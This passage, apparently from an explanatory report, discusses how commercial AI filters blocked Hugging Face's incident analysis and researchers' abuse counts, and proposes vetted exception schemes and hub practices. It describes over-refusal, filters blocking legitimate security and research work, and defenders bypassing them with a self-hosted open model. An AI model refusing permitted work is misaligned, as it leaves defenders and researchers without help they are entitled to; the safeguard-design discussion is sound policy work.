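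The incident supports keeping capable open models available more than it supports keeping modified versions without safeguards, because the team said it used the developer's own release of GLM-5.2. Some defenders may need a modified version for other work, but the team apparently didn't need one for this investigation.

### What defenders and researchers can do

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. They should also save the model file, since a hub could remove it or be offline during an attack. GLM-5.2 is far too big for an ordinary computer, so a small company may need a smaller model or rented machines. The company could try its chosen model on logs from an old incident to see whether the answers are good enough.

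The same filters also restrict researchers. Ghosh and colleagues tried to count the paid requests on Civitai for images of real people. The commercial model they used to sort requests refused the most explicit pictures, so they could submit only the titles and descriptions of requests with adult images. They confirmed 323 requests for real people, including 24 from that group. The count would have missed any request in that group that identified its target only in a picture, so the filter may have hidden some of the abuse they were studying.

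A hub can roughly count a model's legitimate users before restricting it. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for code that named the models in their study and found 1,102 projects using 216 of them. They judged 15 projects to be designed for harmful services. Most of the others were general tools, demonstrations or training programs, and 48 were for research or testing. A general tool can still produce abusive images, so these projects can't all be counted as legitimate uses lost to a restriction. But a hub could use the list to decide whom to warn and to see which projects might break.

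### How exceptions might work

Providers could loosen their filters for everyone who does security work. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Anthropic was adjusting how often its filters block legitimate requests. But a filter that checks only the text will always misclassify some defenders as attackers, because both may send the same code.

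OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes giving the provider more information. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for this purpose, suggests that Hugging Face could have proved its identity, where the logs came from and why it wanted them analysed. The provider could then have allowed that task and kept its other safeguards. In practice this might involve four steps:

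1. A company registers its security team with the provider before any incident.
2. During an incident, a named member of the team confirms the request through a separate channel and shows that the logs came from the company's own systems.
3. The provider allows the model to explain and sort the material for a few days, but not to write new attacks.
4. The provider keeps a record of the exception and reviews it afterwards.

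The separate channel matters because an intruder may already have the company's passwords, as the one at Hugging Face did. If an ordinary login could switch off the filter, the intruder could use the exception too. The company would also have to send sensitive logs to an outsider, which it could avoid by running its own model. Small organisations and independent researchers might struggle to register, so a provider would need to accept a reference from a university or a national cybersecurity agency.

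Hubs could make similar exceptions. After removing a model, a hub could keep a locked copy for vetted researchers to test or use to develop ways to detect its output. It could also share the hashes of removed files with other hubs, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and with people measuring displacement. It should not publish a full list with names and new addresses, because that would give users an index like the one the Civitai archivists built. For models that are illegal to possess, a hub would need legal permission to keep anything.
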